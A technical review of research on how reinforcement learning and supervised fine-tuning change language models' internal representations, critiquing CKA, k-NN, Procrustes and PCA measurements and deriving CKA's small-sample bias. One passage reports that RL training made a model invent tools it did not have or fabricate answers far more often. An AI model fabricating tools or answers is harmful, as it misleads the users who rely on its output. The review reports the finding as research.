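As in Granite, the distance RL moved Nemotron-H's weights hardly depended on where it started. The relative weight change was 0.0002 from the base model and 0.0003 after mid-training. In both models, RL also changed the same types of weight matrix in nearly the same proportions from either start. Yet the resulting models performed very differently. The Granite model that skipped mid-training did much worse in maths and finished about 14 points lower in code and 5 points lower in science. LLaMA-3.1 and Mistral-7B, which also skipped mid-training, stayed near zero on AIME, a difficult American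 school mathematics competition, and ended below their own base models on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

*PRISM* describes this pattern of weight changes as a property of RL itself, but the training settings could explain much of it. Both stages used the AdamW optimiser, which moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Mid-training ran for 25,000 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and RL for 1,000 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁷, so mid-training could move a weight about 2,500 times as far, ignoring learning-rate decay in both stages. RL also included GRPO's penalty on output drift. With settings like these, any training method would have left the weights close to where they began, and two RL runs would have moved them similar distances from almost any starting point. *PRISM* does not include an RL run at the mid-training learning rate or a supervised run at RL's, so it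 cannot separate the effect of RL from the effect of a small step size.

Runwal and colleagues measured the direction of the weight changes for two versions of mid-training, but not for RL from the two starting points. The abstract's claim that RL applies "identical weight changes regardless of starting point" therefore rests on the size and distribution of the changes. The paper also gives no CKA scores for the runs that took a base model straight to RL, which would show what RL alone does to the activations of an ordinary base model. The 0.999 figures are for RL on models that had just been trained on billions of tokens of worked reasoning.

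### Accuracy beside the scores

The next table adds the mid-training step and answer length to the earlier comparison of CKA with MATH500 pass rates. The CKA values come from GSM8K prompts, a different set of maths problems from the MATH500 ones the models answered.

| Model | Training step | Lowest CKA, maths prompts | MATH500 pass rate | Median answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | Mid-training | 0.63 | 16.9% → 75.5% | 120 → 2,254 |
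| Granite-3.3 | RL | 0.9997 | 75.5% → 79.5% | 2,254 → 1,700 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | Mid-training | 0.78 | 2.6% → 43.1% | 158 → 1,052 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | RL | 0.9996 | 43.1% → 64.6% | 1,052 → 1,188 |
| Nemotron-H | Mid-training | 0.41 | 66.6% → 61.6% | 452 → 1,928 |
| Nemotron-H | RL | 0.9993 | 61.6% → 83.0% | 1,928 → 1,780 |

In Nemotron-H, RL produced a 21-point gain, but an earlier mid-training step had the lowest CKA in the study and made the model slightly worse at maths. The three steps with low CKA are the ones that turned short answers into long ones, while RL changed answer length by a quarter or less. With six steps and three models, this is only a tentative pattern. It would make sense if CKA mainly reflected the switch to a new style of answering.

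RL improved Granite most on kinds of question that the CKA scores do not cover. Its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 29.1 after mid-training to above 51 after RL, with either of the two mixtures of RL data. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it rose from 10.6 to between 17 and 20. Granite gained only four points on MATH500, which on its own seems to fit the idea that a high CKA goes with little change in behaviour.

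### Studies that find changed layers

Not all scores are this close to 1. *RL's Razor* (2025), for instance, reports 0.94 between a model and its RL-trained version, using a variant of CKA based on each input's neighbourhood.

*The Reasoning Trap* reports the largest drop in CKA. The starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned. After GRPO on GSM8K, CKA stayed above 0.9 at every layer on maths prompts, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on requests that call for a tool, such as looking up the current time in a town. During the same training run, the model became more likely to invent tools that it did not have. The paper interprets the low scores as a sign that RL on maths had disturbed the model's handling of tools, but it reports only that the change in behaviour occurred alongside the drift.

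An appendix describes a second run that complicates this reading. The researchers trained the same starting checkpoint with GRPO on tool use, then compared the two models on tool prompts and maths problems. CKA dropped similarly on both, to between about 0.86 and 0.88 in the first few layers, although the tool prompts should have scored higher if RL preserved the representations of whatever it trained on. When the model had no tool available, the share of requests on which it invented one or made up an answer rose from 34.8% to 90.2% after training, while its scores on two tests of instruction-following fell by less than three points.

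The two runs together suggest that RL can lower CKA well below the *PRISM* figures, but they are a poor guide to where the drop occurs. In one of the appendix's analyses of the second run, CKA on tool prompts declines smoothly with depth, with no sharp drop at any layer, but in another it drops sharply at the start. The contrast between maths and tool prompts in the first run may also be partly due to the prompts themselves. If the tool requests follow a common template, they will differ from one another less than maths problems do, and the same shift in activations will lower their CKA more.

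Researchers using other measures also disagree about how change varies with depth. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which break each hidden state into a few active "features" from a large learned dictionary. They fitted one dictionary per layer to activations from all stages of a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, and only about ten features changed substantially.

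Most of the features that grew had to do with layout, such as breaks between reasoning steps and the edges of formula blocks. When Du and colleagues added these directions to the starting checkpoint's activations at layer 27, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL. Accuracy with formatting ignored changed much less in both cases. The late-layer edit therefore accounts for the main effect of this short run, which was to make the model present its answers in a form the checker could read. The effect came from a handful of more than a thousand directions, and CKA gives little weight to such a change unless those directions carry a lot of variance.

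*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found the greatest change in the middle layers of a model of the same size. The study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on a multi-turn game and measured how strongly the hidden states separate by turn, using the F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. At layer 12, the F statistic fell from 5,285 to 316 after training. The separation reappeared in the later layers of the trained model, reaching 5,484 by layer 24, and the early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they do mean that the layers RL changes can differ even between models of the same family and size.

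Interventions can show which layers matter for the gain from RL, but similarity scores cannot. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) swapped groups of layers between checkpoints of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and traced the improvements from RL to the middle and late layers. It then repeated RL with some layers frozen. Freezing the late layers lost much of the gain, whereas freezing the early layers produced a better model than ordinary RL. The finding about late layers agrees with Du and colleagues. A nearly flat CKA curve would therefore not show that the layers contributed equally, since a small change at one depth can matter more than an equal change at another.

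The position in the text where hidden states are compared may matter as much as the layer. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell which checkpoint a hidden state came from, at several positions in the text. RL had a large effect on the hidden state at the output token. But classifiers that detect arithmetic errors in a reasoning step worked about equally well on every checkpoint, at all six positions tested and at 16 of 17 layers. *PRISM* averaged hidden states over the prompt, which contains nothing the models wrote, so a change concentrated where the model produces its answer would have had little effect on its scores.

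## Do other measures, and comparisons with supervised training, agree?

Most of the evidence so far comes from linear CKA. Chan and colleagues applied five measures to the same pairs of models, including one pair separated by supervised training instead of RL. On every measure, RL left the model closer to its starting checkpoint than supervised training did, but the apparent size of RL's effect depends heavily on the measure. On one measure, a model given long RL training ended up almost as far from its starting checkpoint as the supervised model did.

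### Three models in a row

The main comparison involves three 1.5-billion-parameter models, each built from the one before. Alibaba released the first, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. DeepSeek trained it to reproduce reasoning traces from its much larger R1 model and released the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. NVIDIA then applied RLVR to the distilled model for much longer than usual, an approach it calls prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). Chan and colleagues compare the first two models as their example of SFT and the last two as their main example of RLVR.

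SFT introduced R1's long style of reasoning, and RLVR then refined a model that already wrote that way, much as RL followed mid-training in *PRISM*. The comparison also used long reasoning traces written by Qwen3-32B as input text. Both models in the RLVR pair had already been trained on similar traces, but only one model in the SFT pair had. Some of the gap between SFT and RLVR may therefore come from the order of the steps and the choice of text.

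The five measures fall into three groups. Same-coordinate correlation and the Procrustes rotation concern individual axes. CKA and k-NN overlap concern how the inputs are arranged, regardless of the axes. Cross-model probes test whether a readout fitted to one model still works on the other. A news-topic classifier transferred better between the two models in the RLVR pair than between those in the SFT pair.

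In Chan and colleagues' heatmaps, CKA stays high across the RLVR step and drops across the SFT step. The RLVR result agrees with the near-perfect scores that Runwal and colleagues found for RL. Same-coordinate correlation is also substantially higher under RLVR than under SFT, where it is weak. Among the RLVR pairs, the ProRL pair departs most clearly from the pattern of each layer matching its counterpart coordinate by coordinate.

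### How many neighbours stay the same

Chan and colleagues average the k-NN overlap over layers. Their score is lower than the share of neighbours kept, so the table also gives an approximate conversion.

| Neighbours compared | Overlap, SFT pair | Neighbours kept | Overlap, RLVR pair (ProRL) | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.052 | about 0.5 of 5 | 0.455 | about 3 of 5 |
| 10 | 0.068 | about 1.3 of 10 | 0.484 | about 6.5 of 10 |
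| 50 | 0.132 | about 12 of 50 | 0.577 | about 37 of 50 |

SFT replaced nearly all of a typical token's ten nearest neighbours, and RLVR replaced about a third. Even after SFT, the overlap between the old and new neighbours was well above chance. With 10,000 token positions, for example, two unrelated lists of ten would share 0.01 members on average.

Losing a third of the nearest neighbours seems like a lot for a model whose CKA stays high. Chan and colleagues conclude that RLVR preserves the global arrangement of the hidden states but reorganises the local one. They suggest that the reorganisation groups related reasoning steps together, but testing this hypothesis would mean looking at which tokens became neighbours.

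The overlap score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In the four-prompt example, reshuffling a useless third coordinate lowered k-NN overlap more than erasing a fact did. Judging whether 0.484 is low requires the overlap between two models that differ only trivially, such as a checkpoint before and after a few steps of unrelated training, and Chan and colleagues list no such pair.

Chan and colleagues' claim that the local changes are irreversible has a similar gap. They turned both models of each pair into text-embedding models using contrastive learning, which pulls matching texts together and pushes other texts apart. The overlap in the RLVR pair did not recover, going from 0.484 to 0.474 at ten neighbours and from 0.577 to 0.531 at fifty. But contrastive learning itself rearranges neighbours, and each embedding model went through it separately. Two embedding models built from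 the same checkpoint with different random seeds might overlap no more than this. Chan and colleagues trained with three seeds for their benchmark results, so they could have made that comparison with little extra work.

### What the Procrustes rotation looks like

To score how closely the Procrustes rotation $Q$ matches axes one to one, Chan and colleagues use a statistic they call inverse row entropy:

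$$H_{\text{inv}} = 1 + \frac{1}{d\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} Q_{ij}^2\,\log Q_{ij}^2$$

The squared entries in each row of $Q$ add up to 1, so they can be read as the proportions of axis $i$ in one model that go to each axis $j$ in the other. If every axis maps to one axis, the score is 1. If every axis spreads evenly over $m$ axes, the score is $1 - \log m/\log d$. The hidden states of these 1.5-billion-parameter models have 1,536 components, so spreading over two axes gives 0.91 and spreading over a hundred gives 0.37.

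With 1,536 dimensions, the bottom of the scale is in practice about 0.10 rather than zero, because the entries of a randomly chosen rotation vary in size by chance. A score near 0.10 therefore means that the two models' axes correspond no better than they would after a random rotation.

Chan and colleagues computed the statistic for one SFT pair and seven RL pairs, using both the reasoning traces and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

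| Starting checkpoint | Trained model | Reasoning traces | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | PSR | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO on chat data | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | 0.16 | 0.83 |
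| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (SFT) | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The two SimpleRL-Zoo models were trained with short GRPO runs on small Qwen models, and their axes stayed almost unchanged. On reasoning traces, the ProRL model scored 0.16, close to the SFT model's 0.11.

The ProRL rotation's score of 0.16 is what one would get if each axis of one model spread evenly over about 470 of the other's 1,536 axes. This does not support Chan and colleagues' description of the rotation as "nearly a permutation matrix", meaning that each axis of one model corresponds to a single axis of the other. Their statement elsewhere in the paper that the axes drift under prolonged RL fits the score much better. They also say that the rotation is close to a permutation for most RLVR pairs. This is true on MMLU-Pro, where six of the seven pairs score above 0.95, but only three of the seven score above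 0.8 on the reasoning traces.

### Does the length of training explain the ProRL result?

Chan and colleagues attribute the drift to prolonged training. Their best support comes from the two GRPO-trained models of 1.5 billion parameters, where SimpleRL-Zoo scored 0.95 on the traces and ProRL scored 0.16. But SimpleRL-Zoo started from an ordinary base model and ProRL from a distilled one, and their training recipes also differed. Prolonged training also doesn't explain the middling scores of the 7B models and Polaris-4B, which Chan and colleagues do not present as prolonged runs.

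Separating the effect of training length from everything else would require checkpoints from a single long run. Du and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, following the features of their 1.5-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of GRPO, and found that the changes built up smoothly. In a longer run, the changes could keep accumulating or level off, as the weights did in *PRISM*, where most of the movement came in the first few hundred steps. Neither study ran long enough to show which happens.

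The choice of text could also explain the low score. The same two models score 0.16 on reasoning traces and 0.83 on MMLU-Pro. A fixed rotation of a layer's whole activation space by ProRL cannot explain the 0.16, because the same weights process both texts and the rotation would appear on both.

ProRL may have changed how the model processes long mathematical reasoning and little else. That would be unsurprising for a model that learned from rewards on its own reasoning. All seven RL pairs also score lower on the traces than on MMLU-Pro.

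But the statistic itself could also produce this pattern. The score weights every axis equally, even those along which the hidden states barely vary. The text determines $Q$ poorly in such directions, where a tiny difference between the models can change the best rotation substantially. With many such directions, $Q$ will have spread-out rows even if the two models match along every direction with appreciable variance. The hidden states for the 32 maths solutions probably vary along fewer directions than those for exam questions from many subjects, so they would leave more of $Q$ undetermined.

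Two other results fit this explanation. Chan and colleagues describe same-coordinate correlation as substantially higher for RLVR than for SFT, but it should have fallen to almost nothing if the axes had mixed as thoroughly as 0.16 implies. The larger models, which have more axes to fit using the same 32 solutions, also mostly score lower than the small ones. Fitting $Q$ separately on each half of the solutions could test this explanation. If the two rotations differed greatly, 0.16 would mostly reflect a shortage of varied text.

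The results for the embedding models raise the same doubt. After contrastive learning, the ProRL pair's score on the traces rose from 0.16 to 0.86, which Chan and colleagues take as evidence that the drift is reversible. But on the same text, the scores of the other three RL pairs they converted fell from 0.95 to 0.88, from 0.99 to 0.98, and from 0.81 to 0.59. It is also hard to see why two separate training runs would undo a genuine mixing of axes. A simpler possibility is that contrastive learning pushed unrelated texts apart, which spread the variance over more directions and made the rotation easier to determine.

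### Supervised and reinforcement learning from the same starting point

The pairs in Chan and colleagues' study come from different developers, who used different data and starting checkpoints. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 maths problems with either SFT or RL. For SFT, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions that Qwen3-32B had written with its long "thinking" mode either on or off. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers.

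They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to measure how far the hidden states had moved. At each layer, they took the average position of the hidden states along two principal directions. They averaged these coordinates over all layers to get one point per model, and reported the distance between the trained model's point and the base model's. The table lists these distances alongside average accuracy on four maths benchmarks and four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation.

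| Model | Shift, maths | Accuracy, maths | Shift, non-reasoning | Accuracy, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | – | 27.7% | – | 45.7% |
| SFT, without thinking | 21.4 | 32.3% | 113.7 | 29.0% |
| SFT, with thinking | 19.2 | 49.8% | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| RL | 8.5 | 53.8% | 36.9 | 53.2% |

RL moved the average hidden state less than SFT did on both kinds of task, and it produced the best maths scores. On maths, its shift was less than half of either SFT shift. This agrees with the CKA heatmaps, but the PCA shift and CKA measure different things. Adding the same vector to every hidden state can produce a large PCA shift but leaves CKA at exactly 1, because centring removes the vector. Rearranging the hidden states around an unchanged average can lower CKA but produces no PCA shift. The size of the PCA shift therefore doesn't show whether training preserved the geometry.

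Averaging over layers before taking the distance weakens the measure further, because opposite shifts at layers 10 and 30, for example, can cancel out. The distances are also only loosely related to accuracy. On the non-reasoning tests, RL and SFT with thinking moved the average almost equally far (36.9 and 38.2), but RL raised accuracy by more than 7 points, while SFT with thinking more than halved it. SFT without thinking moved the average about three times as far but lowered accuracy less.

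Huan and colleagues found a clearer contrast in the models' outputs. They used KL divergence to measure how far each trained model's next-token probabilities had moved from the base model's. On MATH500, it was 0.084 for the RL model and 0.372 for SFT without thinking. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, it was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for SFT without thinking. They also had each trained model write answers and checked where the base model would have ranked each token. On average, a token ranked about one place lower in the base model for the RL model's answers, and 10.6 places lower for those of SFT without thinking. On a short word problem, the RL model wrote 15 tokens whose rank had changed, while the SFT model trained on thinking traces wrote 390.

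### When the model that stands out is the one that changed least

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, compared training methods on a fixed set of attempts that another model had written in advance. Training of this kind is "offline", because the model never learns from its own attempts. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and took about 40,000 maths problems with four attempts at each by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They trained six versions:

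- SFT learns from all the attempts equally.
- RFT learns only from the correct ones.
- RIFT uses all of them but weights them by whether they are correct.
- DFT scales the loss on each token by the probability the model already gives it.
- Offline GRPO weights each attempt by how it compares with the others on the same problem.
- DPO learns from pairs consisting of a preferred attempt and a rejected one.

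All six changed only the attention weights, through a small trainable correction known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

SFT, RFT and RIFT produced nearly the same update to the weights, with cosine similarities of about 0.97. CKA, computed on 100 GSM8K problems, was similarly high between SFT and RIFT, at above 0.99 in every layer, but between offline GRPO and these two it fell to about 0.85 at the last layer. When Nikolich and colleagues compared DPO with offline GRPO or DFT, CKA began at about 0.93 and fell to about 0.45 from layer 25 of 36 onwards. In a second set of models, built on Llama-3.2-3B, it fell similarly, to about 0.62. DPO was also the most accurate method, solving 93.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 87% to 88% for the others.

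DPO reorganised the model most and scored highest after training, but it did so by keeping accuracy that the other methods lost, not by teaching the model much more. The starting checkpoint already solved 94.0% of the problems. DPO solved 94.2% when Nikolich and colleagues evaluated it alongside that checkpoint, while SFT fell to 87.6% and offline GRPO to 87.3%.

CKA is symmetric, so a score of 0.45 between two trained models cannot show which of them moved away from the common starting point. The training settings suggest that the models trained with methods other than DPO did. DPO trained on about 1,800 pairs, compared with about 75,000 attempts for the other methods, and used a learning rate ten times smaller. Its update to the weights was about 13 times smaller than SFT's. Nikolich and colleagues do not report CKA against the starting checkpoint, which would show how far each model moved.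 They warn that the effects of the learning rate and the loss function can't be separated in their results. DPO's accuracy lead on AIME26, a competition set of only 30 problems, is fragile, because DPO solved nine in one evaluation and four in another, while the starting checkpoint solved five.

They also trained two models online, on the models' own attempts, using ordinary GRPO and a related algorithm called DAPO. These solved 93.7% and 93.3% of GSM8K, again close to the starting checkpoint, and the GRPO model's weight update was about a tenth the size of SFT's. The paper gives no CKA scores for either model, so its online runs provide evidence on weights and accuracy but not on hidden states.

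### Whether the weights show the same contrast

The ordinary GRPO update in that study was almost perpendicular to the SFT update, with a cosine of 0.025. With LoRA, a low cosine between two updates doesn't imply that the resulting models behave differently, so this result doesn't prove that RL and SFT do fundamentally different things to a model. Nikolich and colleagues also trained SFT twice with different random seeds, and the cosine between those two updates was only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a model that worked about as well as either, so the two runs had found essentially the same solution even though their updates pointed in very different directions.

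The order of training also seems to matter. *GRRR* (2026) examines chains that run from a base model through SFT to RL. In all of them, SFT accounts for most of the total change in weights, and the RL update is nearly perpendicular to the SFT update. When SFT and RL each start from the same base model, their updates are much more similar. Nikolich and colleagues also started both methods from one checkpoint but found the updates almost perpendicular, although that checkpoint was already instruction-tuned and they trained only its attention weights. The contrast between RL and SFT in Chan and colleagues' pairs could therefore partly reflect that RL came second.

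*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found no difference between SFT and RL in how far training rotated the singular vectors of the attention weight matrices. Both methods rotated the leading vectors by about 25 to 30 degrees and the last ones by nearly 90. However, singular vectors whose singular values are almost equal can rotate a long way after a tiny change to the matrix. The large angles of the last vectors are therefore weak evidence of how much either method changed the model, and the same instability may make the two methods' changes look more alike than they were.

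*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared models by their features, using crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of two models at once. Each feature has one vector for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model, and the relative length of the two shows whether the feature belongs to both models or mainly to one. Most features were about equally strong in both models after either SFT or RL, so by this measure supervised training also preserves most of the base model. The two methods differed in the small number of features that belonged mainly to one model, a difference that an average over the whole layer could easily hide.

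### Hardly any evidence from SVCCA

Chan and colleagues did not use SVCCA, and no published study appears to give an SVCCA score for a language model before and after RL. The closest result is in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which compares Google's Gemma-1-2B with its instruction-tuned version at layer 12. The SVCCA score was 0.84, compared with 0.008 for random pairings.

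The 0.84 score can't replace the missing figure. The study describes the second model only as "fine tuned", so it is unclear how much of the difference came from RL. It also compares features that sparse autoencoders learned for each model, after a filter that kept about half of the feature pairs, so the score is not comparable to a CKA score on hidden states.

Other recent work uses SVCCA for different questions. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found consistently high SVCCA scores between different text-embedding models, with shuffled embeddings as a control. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a variant of SVCCA to compare attention heads within one model and draw a network linking heads that respond alike.

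The popularity of CKA probably explains much of this gap. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of removing knowledge from trained models, notes that CKA has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing networks that started from different random weights, because it identifies corresponding layers more reliably. That advantage doesn't matter for a model and its RL-trained descendant, whose layers already correspond. It is doubtful even for separately trained transformers, since SVCCA did slightly better than CKA in a layer-matching test on translation models, which *Erased, but Not Gone* leaves out. Repeating the study's own comparison using SVCCA gave a similar profile across layers, with less contrast between the early ones.

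Comparing a base model with its RL version by SVCCA would still be useful because it could reveal changes in directions of moderate variance, which have little influence on CKA. The comparison would need far more than the 200 prompts per source in *PRISM*, since canonical correlation analysis is unreliable with so few inputs.

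## Can the score be high for reasons that have nothing to do with the models?

Yes. With few inputs and many dimensions, the plain CKA formula gives a high score even to pure noise. A handful of extreme inputs or activation dimensions can also almost entirely determine the score, and the choice of text can change it a lot. The noise problem is too small to explain the near-perfect scores after RL, but the other two are harder to rule out.

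### Why unrelated noise can score 0.95

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ each hold $n$ rows of $d$ numbers, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The two matrices have nothing to do with each other, so a similarity index ought to score them near 0. CKA compares $K = XX^\top$ with $L = YY^\top$ entry by entry:

1. The diagonal entry $K_{ii}$ is the squared length of row $i$. It adds up $d$ squares that average 1, so it is close to $d$, and so is $L_{ii}$. The $n$ diagonal pairs therefore add about $nd^2$ to the numerator, $\sum K_{ij}L_{ij}$.
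2. An off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two unrelated rows, which averages 0 and has variance $d$. The products of off-diagonal entries are positive as often as negative, so in the numerator they roughly cancel.
3. The denominator squares every entry, so nothing cancels there. For $K$, the diagonal contributes about $nd^2$ and the roughly $n^2$ off-diagonal entries contribute about $d$ each. The total is $nd^2 + n^2d$, and $L$ gives the same.

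The score for two unrelated matrices is therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

All of this score comes from the diagonals. Every input resembles itself in both models, and with few inputs the diagonal makes up most of each matrix. With $d = 4{,}096$, the width of Llama-2-7B, the formula gives 0.98 for 100 inputs, 0.95 for 200 and 0.29 for 10,000.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite a nearly identical approximation that also covers matrices of different widths. They also showed that the problem affects real data. They compared the layers of two image classifiers with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Plain CKA hardly fell for brain scans (fMRI) and did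 not fall at all for magnetic recordings (MEG).

Resampling the inputs does not reveal this bias, because a bootstrap measures how much a score varies between samples, and the bias raises the score of every sample by about the same amount. Runwal and colleagues recomputed their scores on random subsets of 100 prompts and found very little variation. Scores for Gaussian noise would also vary little, since at a width of 4,096 every subset would score about 0.98.

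### Removing the bias

Since the diagonals cause the inflation, the remedy is to leave them out. The quantity that CKA normalises is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for the plain formula is the sum of products of centred entries, divided by $(n-1)^2$. An unbiased estimator replaces $K$ and $L$ with $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, the same matrices with their diagonals set to zero:

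$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde L\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The first term adds up the products of matching off-diagonal entries, and the other two do the work of centring. Debiased CKA uses this estimator throughout:

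$$\mathrm{CKA}_u = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(L,L)}}$$

Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1, and unrelated representations score about 0. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested plain and debiased CKA on random Gaussian matrices with $n = 200$ inputs and $d = 8{,}192$ dimensions. Plain CKA gave 0.976, the value $d/(n+d)$ predicts, and debiased CKA gave 0.001.

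The correction adds little computation. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) averages the unbiased estimator over small batches of inputs, which makes it practical to use many thousands of inputs. The result does not depend on the batch size.

Debiasing assumes that the rows are independent, but tokens from one passage are not. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar hidden states in both models, so they produce large off-diagonal entries in both $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, which setting the diagonal to zero does not remove.

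### How large the bias is in language models

Real activations are far from the worst case, because most of a layer's variance lies along a small share of its directions. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the variances along the principal directions, the derivation above gives a floor of

$$f = \frac{D}{n+D}, \qquad D = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

$D$ is an effective number of dimensions. It equals $d$ when all directions have the same variance and is close to 1 when one direction has nearly all the variance. In *PRISM*, CKA across mid-training fell to 0.41 on 200 maths prompts, which would be very unlikely if the floor were 0.95. A floor no higher than 0.41 implies at most about 140 effective dimensions at that layer.

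For two related models with Gaussian activations and the same $D$, the plain score is about $f + (1-f)c$, where $c$ is the score that unlimited inputs would give, so the bias closes a fraction $f$ of the gap between $c$ and 1. Tang and colleagues published numbers that can be used to check this on real models. They ran 200 questions from TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) through the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven model families, 14 models in all, and compared the last token's hidden state at layer 18.

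| Pairs compared, 200 inputs | Plain CKA | Debiased CKA | Implied floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 8,192 dimensions | 0.976 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| Models from different families (average) | 0.718 | 0.646 | 0.20 |
| Base and instruct versions of one model (average) | 0.843 | 0.801 | 0.21 |

The two rows for real models imply almost the same floor, which suggests the formula is a fair approximation. A floor of 0.2 corresponds to about 50 effective dimensions, although the models' hidden states have thousands of components.

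Sample-size bias cannot explain the near-perfect scores after RL. If the floor were 0.41, a plain score of 0.9993 would become about 0.9988 after debiasing. Even with a floor of 0.95, it would still be about 0.985. The bias matters more for middling scores. With a floor of 0.2, the 0.63 that Runwal and colleagues found for Granite after mid-training would become 0.54.

Researchers can also measure the floor directly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of one matrix so that inputs no longer correspond, recompute the score, and repeat many times. They take a high percentile of the shuffled scores, $\tau$, as the zero point and report an observed score $s$ as $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or as zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. This works for any index. They show that Procrustes has a floor that grows with $d/n$, as CKA does. For k-NN overlap,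 scored as the share of neighbours in common, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$ and doesn't depend on width. When rows are tokens from a few long texts, the shuffling has to take account of which text each token came from.

Gröger and colleagues also warn against reporting the best score over many pairs of layers, because the highest score expected by chance rises with the number of pairs. The *PRISM* figures avoid this problem because they are minimum scores between corresponding layers.

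The correction can be large enough to change a conclusion. One hypothesis is that AI models converge on similar representations as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues retested it on 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but stayed near 0.85 for k-NN overlap.

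Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that reasoning about independent noise carries over to real representations, which are highly structured. They also argue that wider models may score higher partly because extra dimensions let them store features with less interference. This matters when comparing models of different widths, but a base model and its RL-trained version have the same width. Shuffling their actual activations also avoids the problem with independent noise, because it keeps the structure of each model's representations.

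### A few inputs or dimensions can decide the score

A small effective dimension lowers the noise floor, but it also means that a few directions determine the score. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when one principal direction explains nearly all the variance in both representations, linear CKA reduces to the squared cosine between the two models' scores along it:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) \approx \langle u_X, u_Y\rangle^2$$

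Here $u_X$ and $u_Y$ list each input's position along the leading direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose this direction holds 90% of the variance and the other 10% is spread evenly over 100 directions. If training left the leading direction unchanged and replaced the rest with unrelated activations, CKA would still be about 0.9999.

Sometimes a few inputs create the dominant direction. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) investigated why many consecutive layers of large image classifiers get CKA scores close to 1 with one another. In each network, a small group of images produced far larger activations than the rest, and these images shared a simple property such as a blue background. Leaving out the 10% of images with the greatest influence removed the block of similar layers in all three training runs examined.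 In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

The influential pictures also depended on the random seed. One network reacted strongly to blue backgrounds, while the same network trained from another seed reacted to white ones, so their blocks looked very different. Dominant inputs can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. If mid-training changed how strongly a model reacted to a few of the 200 prompts in *PRISM*, CKA could drop sharply even if the arrangement of the other prompts stayed the same.

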